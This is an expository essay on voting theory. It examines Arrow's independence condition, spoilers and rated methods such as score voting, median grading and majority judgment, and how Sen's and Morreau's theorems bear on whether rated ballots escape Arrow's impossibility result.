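Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008), proved something closer to the popular claim. They used Nash's independence axiom, which requires that dropping losers from the ballot leave the winner unchanged. They combined it with the Pareto principle, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and a requirement that ties be negligibly rare. As they restated the theorem in 2019, majority rule meets all these axioms exactly when the rankings that voters might hold cannot form a cycle. If any other ranked method meets them for some set of possible rankings, majority rule does too, and each of those methods fails for some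 set where majority rule succeeds. The theorem establishes where spoilers can occur, but doesn't measure how often they do.

### Is a candidate on the ballot irrelevant?

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that the word "irrelevant" is used for both unavailable options and available ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election. Whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what people thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But Arrow's condition also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was. Arrow defended the condition by saying that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, but this doesn't justify excluding opinions of Nader, which were as easy to observe as opinions of the other candidates.

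*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) applies similar reasoning to Alaska and calls Palin "far from irrelevant" to the order of Peltola and Begich. Palin was a major candidate, so her supporters' ballots stayed with her and had no influence on the choice between the other two. This describes the count accurately but does little to justify it, because many of Palin's supporters had ranked the other two and the count never used those rankings. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* retells the election as a conversation in which the electorate first picks Begich over Peltola, then hears that Palin is also available, rejects her, and switches to Peltola. The voters seem to have learned nothing about Begich that would explain the switch.

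Mackie's objection has more force where opinions about a third option reveal something about the other two. Marc Fleurbaey gives an example from economics. Ann and Bob have different amounts of apples and oranges, and we want to know whether moving some fruit from Bob to Ann would be an improvement. One test of fairness is whether each of them likes their own basket at least as much as the other's. To apply it, we need to know what they think of a division in which they swap baskets. The swap is a third option, so under Arrow's condition we can't take their view of it into account.

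Holliday and Pacuit want to prevent spoilers but think that Arrow's condition demands too much. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. A beats both rivals by two votes to one and should clearly finish above B. If the second voter then swaps A and C, her ballot reads B-C-A, and the majorities form a cycle in which the three candidates' positions are symmetrical. A method that treats voters and candidates equally has to declare a tie. But no voter has changed her order of A and B, so Arrow's condition requires A to stay above B. In their view, a two-to-one majority can be enough for a victory when the electorate's preferences are coherent but not when they form a cycle.

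They therefore propose a weaker condition, under which A's victory over B must survive a change in the other preferences only if the change creates no new or stronger cycles. This leads them to a method called Split Cycle. In every majority cycle, the counters discard the win or wins with the smallest margin, and the remaining wins stand. If a candidate would win without some rival in the race, a majority prefers her to that rival, and the rival loses, then under Split Cycle she remains among the winners when the rival enters, although a tiebreaker may be necessary. *Split Cycle* (2020) argues that we should not try to prevent every case in which a loser's presence affects the result. That seems right, since any ranked method that settles two-way races by majority has such cases when there is a cycle.

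Iain McLean defends Arrow's condition on different grounds. He says that without it "you have gross manipulability", which is an argument about strategic voting.

### Maskin's case for the Borda count

Defenders of the Borda count object that independence ignores useful information. Maskin's example again has 100 voters. At first 45 rank the candidates A, C, B and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. A wins the Borda count with 145 points to 110 for B and 45 for C. Then the 45 voters move C to the bottom, making their ballots A, B, C. B now wins with 155 points to A's 145. This violates independence, but Maskin thinks the change of winner may be reasonable. By first placing C between A and B, the 45 voters gave some evidence that they saw a large gap between the two.

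He makes this precise with an observer who knows only the voters' rankings and has no prior information that distinguishes the candidates. For any three levels of satisfaction (high, middle and low), a voter who ranks the candidates A, C, B gets the high level from A and the low level from B. A voter who ranks them A, B, C gets the high level from A and the middle level from B, which is a smaller gap. For this observer, any given set of three levels is as likely under one ranking as under the other, so the expected gap between A and B is larger when C comes between them. Without further assumptions, the observer can infer nothing else about the strength of preferences.

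Maskin therefore weakens the independence condition. Under his version, the collective order of A and B must be the same in two profiles if every voter orders A and B the same way in both and ranks the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count passes this test, because a voter's contribution to A's lead over B depends only on how many places separate them. Instant-runoff voting still fails it. In the earlier example, C's 35 supporters ranked no one between B and A before or after they moved C to the bottom, yet the winner changed.

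Maskin's main theorem states that the Borda count is the only continuous social welfare function that satisfies unrestricted domain, this modified condition and four others. The first three of these others require the function to treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and respond positively when a candidate rises on some ballots. The fourth requires that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top of it also comes top when the groups vote together. This last requirement is essential because other rules also meet the modified condition, as *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows. Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters by limiting the effect that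 a small change in preferences can have.

Maskin also says his condition is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate who changes the result when some voters move her from last place to first. Nobody ranks C first in his own example, so C does not count as a spoiler under his definition. In the first version of that election, A wins although a majority of voters rank B first. If C withdraws, B beats A by 55 to 45, so C is a spoiler by the ordinary definition.

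Holliday and Pacuit, replying to an earlier version of Maskin's condition, give an example with five voters. Three prefer A to C and two prefer C to A, so A wins a two-way race. Then B enters, and every voter ranks her immediately below C. The ballots are now A, C, B for three voters and C, B, A for two. C wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for B, because B's entry widened C's lead over A from one place to two on two ballots and left A's lead at one place on the other three.

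None of the five voters feels any more strongly about A and C than before. This exposes a weakness in Maskin's inference, which depends on the observer being unable to tell the candidates apart in advance. That may be a fair assumption when a society is choosing its voting method, but once the method is in force, parties decide whom to nominate. A party that supports C gains by also nominating someone very similar to her but slightly less popular.

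Maskin rejects ballots that ask voters how strong their preferences are, partly for Arrow's practical reason and partly because he expects voters to exaggerate even when there are only two candidates.

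## How rated methods meet Arrow's conditions

A rated ballot lets a voter state how strongly she prefers A to B, which the observer in Maskin's argument has to guess from her ranking. Arrow's theorem does not cover rated methods, but they can still do badly by his standards. To find out how they do, we have to restate his conditions for grades and check each one.

### The conditions restated

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this with a small change to Arrow's framework. Let L be a set of grades in a fixed order. They can be numbers, letters, stars or words such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. Voter i's ballot is a function Gᵢ that gives each candidate x a grade Gᵢ(x), and a profile is a list of such functions, G₁ to Gₙ. The rule f still returns a ranking of the candidates, perhaps with ties. If we read Gᵢ(x) > Gᵢ(y) as a strict preference for x, Arrow's conditions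 become:

- Unrestricted domain: f returns a result for every list of n grade functions. A voter can therefore give any candidate any grade, whatever grades she gives the others.
- Social ordering: the result is always a weak ordering.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter grades x higher than y, then x comes out above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter d such that, in every profile and for all candidates x and y, x comes out above y whenever d grades x higher.
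- Independence: if every voter gives x the same grade in one profile as in another, and likewise for y, then f orders x and y the same way in both.

### Score voting and median grading, condition by condition

Score voting meets the first two conditions because any list of scores has a total, and ranking candidates by their totals never produces a cycle. It meets weak Pareto because if every voter scores x above y, x also has the higher total. It has no dictator when there are two or more voters. Suppose one voter gives x a 1 and y a 0, while everyone else gives x a 0 and y a 10. Then y finishes above x, even though the first voter prefers x.

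Independence holds because each candidate's total is the sum of that candidate's scores, so changing the scores for z can't affect the totals for x or y. The Borda count also adds up points for each candidate, but the points a voter gives x depend on how many candidates she ranks below x. If she moves z from below x to above x, x gets fewer points.

If a losing candidate withdraws and voters don't change their scores for the others, the other totals stay the same. Score voting therefore has no spoilers if voters would give the remaining candidates the same scores without her. Warren Smith, an advocate of score voting, assumes this in his check of Arrow's conditions, where he argues that a voter's score for C doesn't affect her scores for A and B. That is a claim about voters' behavior that the counting rule can't guarantee, because voters may adjust their scores to the candidates who are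 standing.

Median grading ranks the candidates by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, every candidate has a median grade, and because grades are ordered, the medians can be ranked. The method also satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose five voters all grade x higher than y. At least three of them give y her median grade or better, so those three give x a grade above y's median, which means x's median is also above y's. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of voters.

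No voter is a dictator if there are at least three voters and at least two grades. Suppose one voter grades A good and B poor, and everyone else does the reverse. A's median is then poor and B's is good. Independence holds as before, because the counters find x's median using only the grades in x's own column. With an even number of voters, they can take the lower of the two middle grades, and all these arguments still work.

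### What changes in the independence condition

The restated independence condition is weaker than Arrow's, as an election with three voters and scores from 0 to 10 shows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 0 |
| Median | 10 | 8 | 0 |

B wins under score voting by 26 points to 24. Suppose voter 3 comes to like A more and raises A's score from 4 to 7. A then wins by 27 to 26, although voter 3 still prefers B and no voter has changed how they rank the two. Arrow's original condition forbids this change of winner, but the restated condition allows it because one of A's scores has changed.

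Score voting thus satisfies the restated condition and violates the original. Smith acknowledges this in a passage he labels "the fine print", where he explains that several wordings of independence are equivalent for rankings but not for ratings, and that score voting fails some of them. Score voting also fails a condition in a later theorem by Kfir Eliaz, which combines Arrow's result with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. That condition allows the collective order of A and B to be reversed only if some voter changes her own preference between them.

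Whether the restatement is fair depends on why we want independence. When we compare A with B, Arrow's condition excludes both voters' opinions about other candidates and the strength of their preferences between A and B. The restated version excludes only the opinions about other candidates. Spoilers and Arrow's story of the dead candidate give us reasons to exclude those opinions, but not to ignore how strongly voters feel about A and B. Ignoring the strength of preferences requires a separate argument, which Arrow gave.

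The proof of Arrow's theorem does not carry over to rated methods. In the proof, if a group prevails over everyone else on one pair of candidates in a single profile, it must also prevail in every profile where the voters divide the same way on that pair. With scores, the group may prevail in one such profile because its members feel strongly and lose in another because they are nearly indifferent.

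The same change blocks the step in Arrow's proof where a decisive group is split and one of its parts must also be decisive. Suppose 21 voters use whole-number scores from 0 to 10. If 20 of them score x higher than y, they give x a lead of at least 20 points, and the remaining voter can reduce that lead by at most 10. Any group of 20 is therefore decisive. A group of 19 is not, because it may give x a lead of only 19 points, and the other two voters can give y 20 points more than x. So when a group of 20 is split, neither part is decisive.

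### Ordered grades are enough

A rated method can get around Arrow's theorem without measuring strength of preference, as median grading shows. Suppose every 8 in the table becomes a 6. The grades stay in the same order, since 6 is still between 4 and 10, but B's total falls from 26 to 22 and A wins under score voting. A has the highest median with either set of labels. Relabeling that keeps the grades in order can change the result of score voting but not of median grading.

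The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this way of avoiding Arrow's impossibility result to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who described it in a 2007 article and a 2010 book. Their method, majority judgment, refines median grading by adding a rule for breaking ties, which occur often when many voters use few grades. The counters remove one copy of the shared median grade from each tied candidate and compare the medians of the remaining grades, repeating this until they differ.

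Suppose five voters grade two candidates as follows, from best to worst:

| | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Good | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| B | Excellent | Excellent | Good | Poor | Poor |

A and B both have a median grade of "good." To break the tie, the counters remove one "good" from each candidate, which leaves each with four grades, and compare the lower of the two middle grades. That grade is "acceptable" for A and "poor" for B, so A wins. The comparison uses only the grades of A and B, so majority judgment still satisfies the restated independence condition.

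Balinski and Laraki require voters to share a "common language" of grades. If voters set very different standards for the same grade, the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's then applies.

### What approval voting leaves out

Approval voting does not need to measure strength of preference either, because it has only two grades and relabeling them cannot change which candidate has the most approvals. It meets the restated conditions for the same reasons as score voting, but weak Pareto is a limited guarantee here because voters who all prefer one candidate to another may still approve both.

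In the earlier election with 21 voters, every voter ranks B above D. Suppose the eight voters who rank A first approve only of A. The seven who rank the candidates B-D-C-A approve of B and D, and the six who rank them C-B-D-A approve of everyone except A. B and D then tie for first place with 13 approvals each, ahead of A with 8 and C with 6. If the tie is settled by lot, D may win although all 21 voters prefer B.

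This doesn't violate the restated condition, which applies only when every voter gives B a higher grade than D. Here each voter gives both the same grade because her ballot has too few grades to record all her preferences. D still cannot finish strictly ahead of B as long as voters who approve of a candidate also approve of everyone they like better. Longer scales make such ties less likely, but a voter with more candidates than grades has to give some of them the same grade.

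### When ratings overrule a majority

A more serious objection to score voting is that it can defeat a candidate whom most voters rank first. In the first table, voters 1 and 2 of the three rank A first, so A beats each of her rivals head-to-head. Plurality, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and every Condorcet method would elect A, but score voting elects B.

Supporters of score voting see this as the purpose of the scores. Voters 1 and 2 each score B two points lower than A, but voter 3 scores B six points higher. Everyone gives B at least an 8, while one voter gives A only a 4. If the points mean the same from one voter to the next, B is the better choice for the group as a whole, and a method that ignored these differences would discard information the voters had provided.

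Maskin doubts that scores for candidates have a clear meaning. In a radio transcript reproduced in Shentrup's *Eric Maskin on Range Voting* (2017), he says that scoring makes sense in Olympic diving, where judges have well-defined criteria, but that it is much less clear how to judge candidates. Hillinger, in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005), thinks instead that voting should follow other fields, such as education, where teachers grade students and schools combine the grades. But teachers are supposed to assess the same thing, such as a student's grasp of algebra, while voters disagree about what makes a good president as well as about who would be one. The comparison with grading therefore seems to favor Maskin.

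Median grading elects A here, but it can overrule a majority too. Suppose three voters grade two candidates:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Good |
| Voter 2 | Poor | Terrible |
| Voter 3 | Terrible | Acceptable |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer A, but A's median is poor and B's is acceptable, so B wins. This result is harder to defend as a response to strong feelings, because the method does not measure how far apart the grades are. Defenders of the method have to say that the group is judging each candidate on her merits, and that the median judgment of B is better.

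Rated methods must overrule some majorities to avoid spoilers. Any method that settles two-way races by majority vote, whether ranked or rated, has spoilers whenever there is a cycle, because the proof does not depend on what is on the ballots. STAR voting, for example, uses scores to choose two finalists and then elects the one whom more voters scored higher. With the three voters in the first table, A and B are the finalists and A wins by two votes to one. STAR cannot avoid spoilers, because a STAR election with two candidates is a majority vote.

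No voting method, ranked or rated, can both avoid spoilers and guarantee that the majority's choice wins every two-candidate race. Reformers who choose score voting because it has no spoilers must accept that B can beat A in a two-candidate race even when 51 percent of voters prefer A.

### Why Arrow admitted only rankings

Arrow objected to adding people's utilities in part because he doubted that even one person's utility can be measured. His reasoning, which Hillinger quotes, was that statements about a person's utility have meaning only as statements about what she would choose. If a set of utility numbers explains her choices, any other set that puts the options in the same order explains them equally well, so the gaps between the numbers mean nothing, even for one person. Arrow concluded that comparing those gaps between people must also be meaningless.

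An obvious reply was that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to measure a person's utilities from her choices between gambles. For example, someone who would accept an even chance of A or C in place of a certain B values B no more than halfway between A and C. Arrow answered that a theory of choice under uncertainty was irrelevant to social choice. Hillinger agrees, but replies that the theory of how consumers choose goods under certainty is just as irrelevant. Economists can explain purchases without measuring utility, but it doesn't follow that voters have nothing meaningful to report about the strength of their preferences.

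Hillinger also traces Arrow's view to the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that economists had no scientific basis for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Hillinger objects that Robbins was talking about what economists can recommend as scientists, whereas in an election the voters make the judgments and the counters only add them up. His objection seems right about counting votes. A town can add up its residents' scores and elect the candidate with the highest total without any theory of utility. It needs one only to claim that the winner brings the residents the most satisfaction.

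He goes further and argues that nobody can avoid comparing people's gains and losses, because any decision that isn't unanimous leaves some people worse off and so implies that the gains to others outweigh their losses. This argument is less convincing, because a person can support majority rule for giving everyone an equal say without believing that the winners always gain more than the losers lose.

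### Early critics and Hillinger's claim

Economists proposed using strength of preference almost as soon as Arrow's book appeared. In 1952 Murray Kemp and Athanasios Asimakopulos described a procedure for social choice that used cardinal utilities, which they said became possible once they abandoned Arrow's Condition 3 (independence). Yew-Kwang Ng complained in 1971 that it "should be common knowledge" by then that the theorem holds only because strength of preference is left out. Today's advocates of score voting say their method satisfies independence, but they mean the restated condition, not Arrow's original, which Kemp and Asimakopulos gave up.

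John Harsanyi, the best-known defender of adding utilities, published his main argument in 1955. Arrow supervised his doctoral thesis at Stanford from 1956 to 1958 and later wrote that Harsanyi's early papers had "dazzled" him. Yet Hillinger notes with some surprise that the chapter Arrow added to his book in 1963 to cover new developments doesn't mention Harsanyi. In 1979, Harsanyi wrote that the utilitarian sum meets all of Arrow's requirements by using information that Arrow's framework excludes.

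Hillinger claims more broadly that all voting procedures in actual use are cardinal. In his view, voters always assign numbers to candidates and the counters always add them up. Traditional methods differ from score voting only in restricting which numbers a voter may use. Plurality uses the scores 0 and 1, but a voter can give only one candidate a 1. Without that restriction, plurality becomes approval voting. Hillinger calls the unrestricted methods utilitarian voting and knows of no argument for the restrictions. He favors a scale of −1, 0 and 1, which lets people vote for or against a candidate or abstain.

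Some voting methods do more than add up one set of scores. Instant-runoff voting eliminates candidates in rounds, and minimax compares them in pairs. Using numbers does not by itself exempt a method from Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies to plurality and Borda because, under both, a voter's ranking determines every number on her ballot.

His point about restrictions is better, as the restated conditions show. If we treat plurality votes as scores of 0 and 1, a candidate's total depends only on the scores she receives, just as under score voting. Plurality then passes the independence test but fails unrestricted domain, because it rejects any ballot with two 1s. This restriction also causes spoilers in plurality elections. C's supporters have to give B a 0 while C is running, however much they like B, and can give B a 1 only if C is not running. A rated ballot lets them support both candidates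 when both are running.

In his book, Arrow briefly considered adding up people's utilities and rejected the idea. He assumed that each person's best available option counts as 1 and her worst as 0, so removing one option can change the values of the rest. Hillinger calls this a blind spot, because voters could instead use a fixed scale on which a candidate's score doesn't depend on who else is standing.

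### What Arrow said in 2012

Advocates of rated voting often say that Arrow came to agree with them. They cite *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in October 2012 by the Center for Election Science, an American organization that promotes approval voting. In it, Arrow described another way of thinking about the problem, "which is not included in my theorem". Instead of ranking the candidates, each voter could sort them into three or four classes, such as very good, good and bad. He said that this would provide more information than he had asked for and that it "changes the nature of voting".

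The interviewer then asked Arrow to confirm that his theorem applies to ranking systems, and he said yes. When the interviewer added that approval voting is a cardinal system, not a ranking system, Arrow replied that this "in effect implies more information". He was also "a little inclined to think" that score systems with three or four classes are probably the best, despite what he had said about manipulation, and he mentioned that Balinski's studies in France seemed to support them.

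Smith reports that Arrow agreed his theorem does not apply to methods like score voting, and that he believed score voting with three or four levels was probably the best single-winner method. The first claim is fair, but the second overstates a tentative remark and omits Arrow's reservation about manipulation. It also isn't clear that Arrow meant score voting in Smith's sense, where points are added up. His examples of ratings were words, and the researcher he named is known for a method that uses medians.

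The Stanford Encyclopedia says Arrow came to see possibilities for democracy that his framework "unnecessarily rules out". The word "unnecessarily" goes further than Arrow did in the remarks advocates usually quote. In those remarks he accepts that we have some idea how strongly people feel, which is a change from 1951, but he doesn't say that one voter's points can be measured against another's. He also doesn't retract any part of the theorem, and he had no need to, because it covers only rankings.

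## When the escape from Arrow's theorem fails

Arrow doubted that anyone could measure strength of preference or compare it between people. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds even if we can measure how strongly each person feels, as long as we can't make comparisons between people. Whether rated ballots escape the theorem in practice therefore depends on what voters' marks mean and how voters choose them.

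### Sen's theorem

Sen replaced each voter's ranking with a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number Uᵢ(x) to every option x. In place of Arrow's social welfare function, he used a rule F that turns each profile of utility functions into a collective ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over much as they did for grades. Independence requires F to order x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter's utilities for x and y are the same in both.

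Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature because they have different zeros and units. If utilities work like this, we can replace Uᵢ with aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, for any positive aᵢ and any bᵢ, without changing anything about voter i. If we can also choose aᵢ and bᵢ separately for each voter, the utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. F should then give the same ranking before and after such a conversion, since nobody's preferences have changed. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this requirement information invariance.

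To see why Arrow's theorem applies again, take two options x and y, and two profiles U and V such that each voter orders x and y the same way in both profiles.

- If voter i prefers one of the two, let aᵢ = (Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(y)) / (Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(y)). This is positive because both differences have the same sign. If she is indifferent, let aᵢ = 1.
- Let bᵢ = Vᵢ(x) − aᵢUᵢ(x). The converted function aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ then gives x and y exactly the same numbers as Vᵢ does.
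- By invariance, F returns the same ranking for the converted profile as for U.
- By independence, F orders x and y the same way for the converted profile as for V.

So F orders x and y the same way in U and V, even if the two profiles share nothing except each voter's order of x and y. This is Arrow's original independence condition. Since it holds for every pair, F gives the same result for any two profiles with the same rankings. F is therefore a social welfare function in Arrow's sense, and if it meets his other conditions and there are at least three options, it has a dictator.

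The earlier example with three voters shows what the conversion does. Suppose the scores are the voters' utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 0 |

If we divide voter 3's numbers by 6 and add 8⅓, they become 9 for A, 10 for B and 8⅓ for C. The gap between B and A is still one and a half times the gap between A and C, so the new numbers describe the same preferences. But A now has 29 points to B's 26. Without a common unit, we have no reason to prefer one set of totals to the other.

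Without comparisons between people, the only meaningful facts about a voter's strength of preference are ratios like this one, and a ratio of two different gaps requires at least three options. Independence requires F to rank each pair of options using only voters' preferences between those two, so a rule that uses these ratios must give up independence. Relative utilitarianism is one such rule. It rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Brandl and Brandt note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) that Dhillon and Mertens characterized this rule in 1999 using a weakened form of independence.

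In 1967, the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that an impossibility like Arrow's would also hold if both the individuals and the group had von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which can be worked out from choices between gambles. The group then needs consistent preferences about gambles as well as a ranking of the options. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture with an added axiom of continuity and showed that it fails without the axiom. Brandl and Brandt describe the result as covering four or more alternatives and report that Hylland (1980), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, later found continuity to be unnecessary. These accounts seem to conflict on whether continuity is needed, perhaps because the theorem has several versions, some of which combine the utilities themselves while others combine the preferences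 that the utilities represent.

### How much comparison is enough

Sen's theorem shows that comparisons between people are necessary, but they need not be complete. Adding utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) calls this cardinal unit comparability. If voter 1 adds 5 to all her numbers, every option's total rises by 5 and the order stays the same.

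Other rules need less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives the example of maximin, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is under each. It requires knowing only who is worse off than whom, not by how much. In the table, the lowest number is 4 for A and 8 for B, so maximin chooses B. A rule that counts how many people fall below zero, and uses one person's preferences to break ties, needs only a zero point that is the same for everyone.

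Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only the cases where welfare is fully comparable or not comparable at all. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) illustrated partial comparability with the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match his utilities exactly to theirs. Sen added that quite limited comparisons are often enough to reach a decision.

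The same reasoning shows how secure B's lead is. If B won instead of A, voters 1 and 2 would each lose 2 points and voter 3 would gain 6. Even if we don't know exactly how much one voter's point is worth compared with another's, B stays ahead of A as long as each voter's points are worth less than one and a half times as much as any other voter's. If the ratio could be one and a half or more, we can't rank A against B, although C is last in any case.

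Sen's argument supports score voting less than it may seem to. He was mainly concerned with judgments of social welfare, such as whether a policy leaves people better off, and he thought such judgments should draw on information beyond votes. He said there is "no direct way" to get comparisons of people's well-being from voting data. Similarly, *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* shows that, under five assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but finding the weights requires comparisons between people, which ballots do not supply.

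### Equal scales as a rule of fairness

Advocates of score voting can reply that they don't need to measure anyone's welfare. Score voting gives every voter the same scale from 0 to 10 to treat them as equals, just as plurality gives everyone one vote. On this view, Sen's theorem doesn't apply to the count, because a voter who writes 9 instead of 4 has cast a different vote, and the counters have no reason to treat the two ballots as equivalent.

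Like Hillinger's reply to Robbins, this defends the counting rule but doesn't show that B would bring the voters more satisfaction than A.

Someone might try to recover the stronger claim by assuming that the best outcome is worth the same to everyone, and so is the worst. The philosopher Daniel Hausman discussed this idea in 1995, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains why it may be unfair. The assumption would treat a modest person eating cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar. In an election, it would give a voter who would be happy with any candidate the same weight as one whose livelihood depends on the result. Most people accept equal weight as a principle of political equality, but it probably doesn't describe how much each voter has at stake.

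The convention also leaves voters free to decide how to turn their preferences into marks, and this affects whether score voting has spoilers.

### When a losing candidate withdraws

In the table, C is last on every ballot and has no points. Suppose C withdraws and nobody's opinion of A or B changes. If the voters keep the same scores, B still wins by 26 to 24. But voters may rescale, giving 10 to the best of the remaining candidates and 0 to the worst:

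| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

A now wins by 20 to 10, so C was a spoiler. Voters 1 and 2 had given B an 8 because they much preferred B to C. With C gone, B is the candidate they like least.

A smaller adjustment would have the same effect. If each voter moves a fraction t of the way from her old scores to the rescaled ones, A has 24 − 4t points and B has 26 − 16t, so A wins once t is more than one sixth. For example, when t is one quarter, voters 1 and 2 lower B from 8 to 6, voter 3 lowers A from 4 to 3, and A wins by 23 points to 22.

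The same thing can happen under approval voting. Suppose each voter approves of every candidate she rates above her average rating for those running. With C in the race, voters 1 and 2 have an average of 6 and approve of both A and B. Voter 3 has an average of about 4.7 and approves only of B. B wins with three approvals to A's two. Without C, the averages are 9 for the first two voters and 7 for the third, so each voter approves only of her favorite, and A wins two to one.

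Median grading can fail too. Suppose three voters give A scores of 10, 3 and 0, B scores of 7, 0 and 10, and C scores of 0, 10 and 5, in that order. Each voter has used both ends of the scale, and B wins with a median of 7, ahead of C with 5 and A with 3. If C withdraws and the voters rescale, A gets two 10s and a 0, B gets two 0s and a 10, and A wins. When only two candidates are left and everyone rescales, score voting and median grading become majority votes, and so does approval voting if each voter approves only of her preferred candidate.

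These methods still satisfy the restated independence condition, because that condition covers only the step from marks to result. The spoiler affects the earlier step, in which voters turn their preferences into marks for A and B. An election held under score voting can therefore violate independence even though the counting rule satisfies it.

This distinction matters less for ranked methods. If C withdraws, an honest voter who ranked the candidates A, B, C now ranks them A, B, so her old ballot determines her new one. With a rated ballot, she can choose whether to keep her old scores for A and B or change them, even if she is honest.

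If every voter rescales her scores, score voting becomes, in effect, relative utilitarianism. Each score is 10 × (Uᵢ(x) − m) / (M − m), where M and m are the voter's utilities for the best and worst candidates standing. Changing the zero or unit of her utility scale doesn't change the score, so the procedure meets the invariance requirement, and by Sen's theorem it must fail at least one of Arrow's other conditions. It fails independence, because M and m may come from candidates outside the pair being compared.

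### When voters have different standards

When voters grade candidates in words, they may disagree about how good a candidate has to be to deserve the word "good", even if none of them uses it to mean "better than the other candidates". In an example from Morreau's *Grading in Groups* (2016), a teacher called Mr. Easy gives a B for a test score as low as 60 percent. Another teacher, Ms. Measly, requires at least 85 percent for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65.

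| | Score and grade from Mr. Easy | Score and grade from Ms. Measly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

Anyone who sees only the grades will think that Jack did better. The scores behind them favor Jill.

Morreau's general argument assumes that each grader has a private, fairly precise estimate of how good each item is, and thresholds that divide the range of estimates into grades. Suppose a grader rates three candidates good, acceptable and poor, and we know nothing about her thresholds. Her estimates might be 70, 50 and 20 out of 100. But a more generous grader with the same estimates could have written excellent, good and acceptable. Since we can't tell which kind of grader she is, we can learn only the order of the candidates from her grades.

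If this is true of every grader, and their thresholds may differ in any way, a profile of grades contains no more information than a profile of rankings. A grading rule is sound if, whenever it places one item above another, combining the graders' private estimates directly would give the same order, for all private estimates that fit the reported grades. Morreau then uses Arrow's theorem to show that, with three or more items and under conditions close to Arrow's, no grading rule is sound. He also assumes that the method of combining the private estimates satisfies independence.

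In such a case, median grading still meets the restated conditions and produces a winner, but nobody can be sure that the winner is the candidate the voters collectively think best. Morreau compares this with Sen's theorem, in which the lack of comparability between people's utilities leaves only the rankings as information. In Morreau's case, uncertainty about how people use words has the same effect.

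Morreau's result concerns an extreme case, and he shows that grading can work well at the other extreme. Suppose two graders both divide a scale from 0 to 1 into fifths for the grades F, D, C, B and A, but may award only A, C or F. If one gives an A and the other a C, the average of their estimates must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the range for a B. Likewise, for every other combination, the grade midway between the two awarded matches the average estimate. It is largely an open question how much agreement about thresholds is enough between these extremes.

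Balinski and Laraki answer that voters need a common language of grades and can acquire one. They regard a grade as an absolute judgment of a candidate's merit, distinct from how much the voter wants that candidate to win. Their example is the 2002 French presidential election. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin, and were delighted when he beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in the runoff. Yet Balinski and Laraki say most of these voters would probably have graded Chirac acceptable or poor against any opponent. They expect debates, campaign materials and news coverage to teach the public what the grades mean.

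Morreau doubts that a whole electorate could come to share a grading standard. Expert panels learn one from worked examples, checklists and calibration meetings, but nobody could put every voter through such training. Survey researchers can correct afterward for differences in how respondents use words, but correcting ballots after an election would be tampering. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, find it intuitively plausible that people come to share an understanding of grades over time. They add that Balinski and Laraki's theory has no formal account of what grades mean, which makes this claim hard to state precisely. If a voter raises her score for A from 4 to 7, her ballot alone doesn't show whether she has come to like A more or has become a more generous grader.

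The phrase "common language" suggests both absolute grades and common standards, but they solve different problems. Absolute grades are enough to prevent spoilers, because each voter gives a candidate the same grade whoever else is standing. One voter can be stricter than another, as long as neither changes her standards when a candidate withdraws. Common standards support the claim that the winner is the candidate the electorate thinks best.

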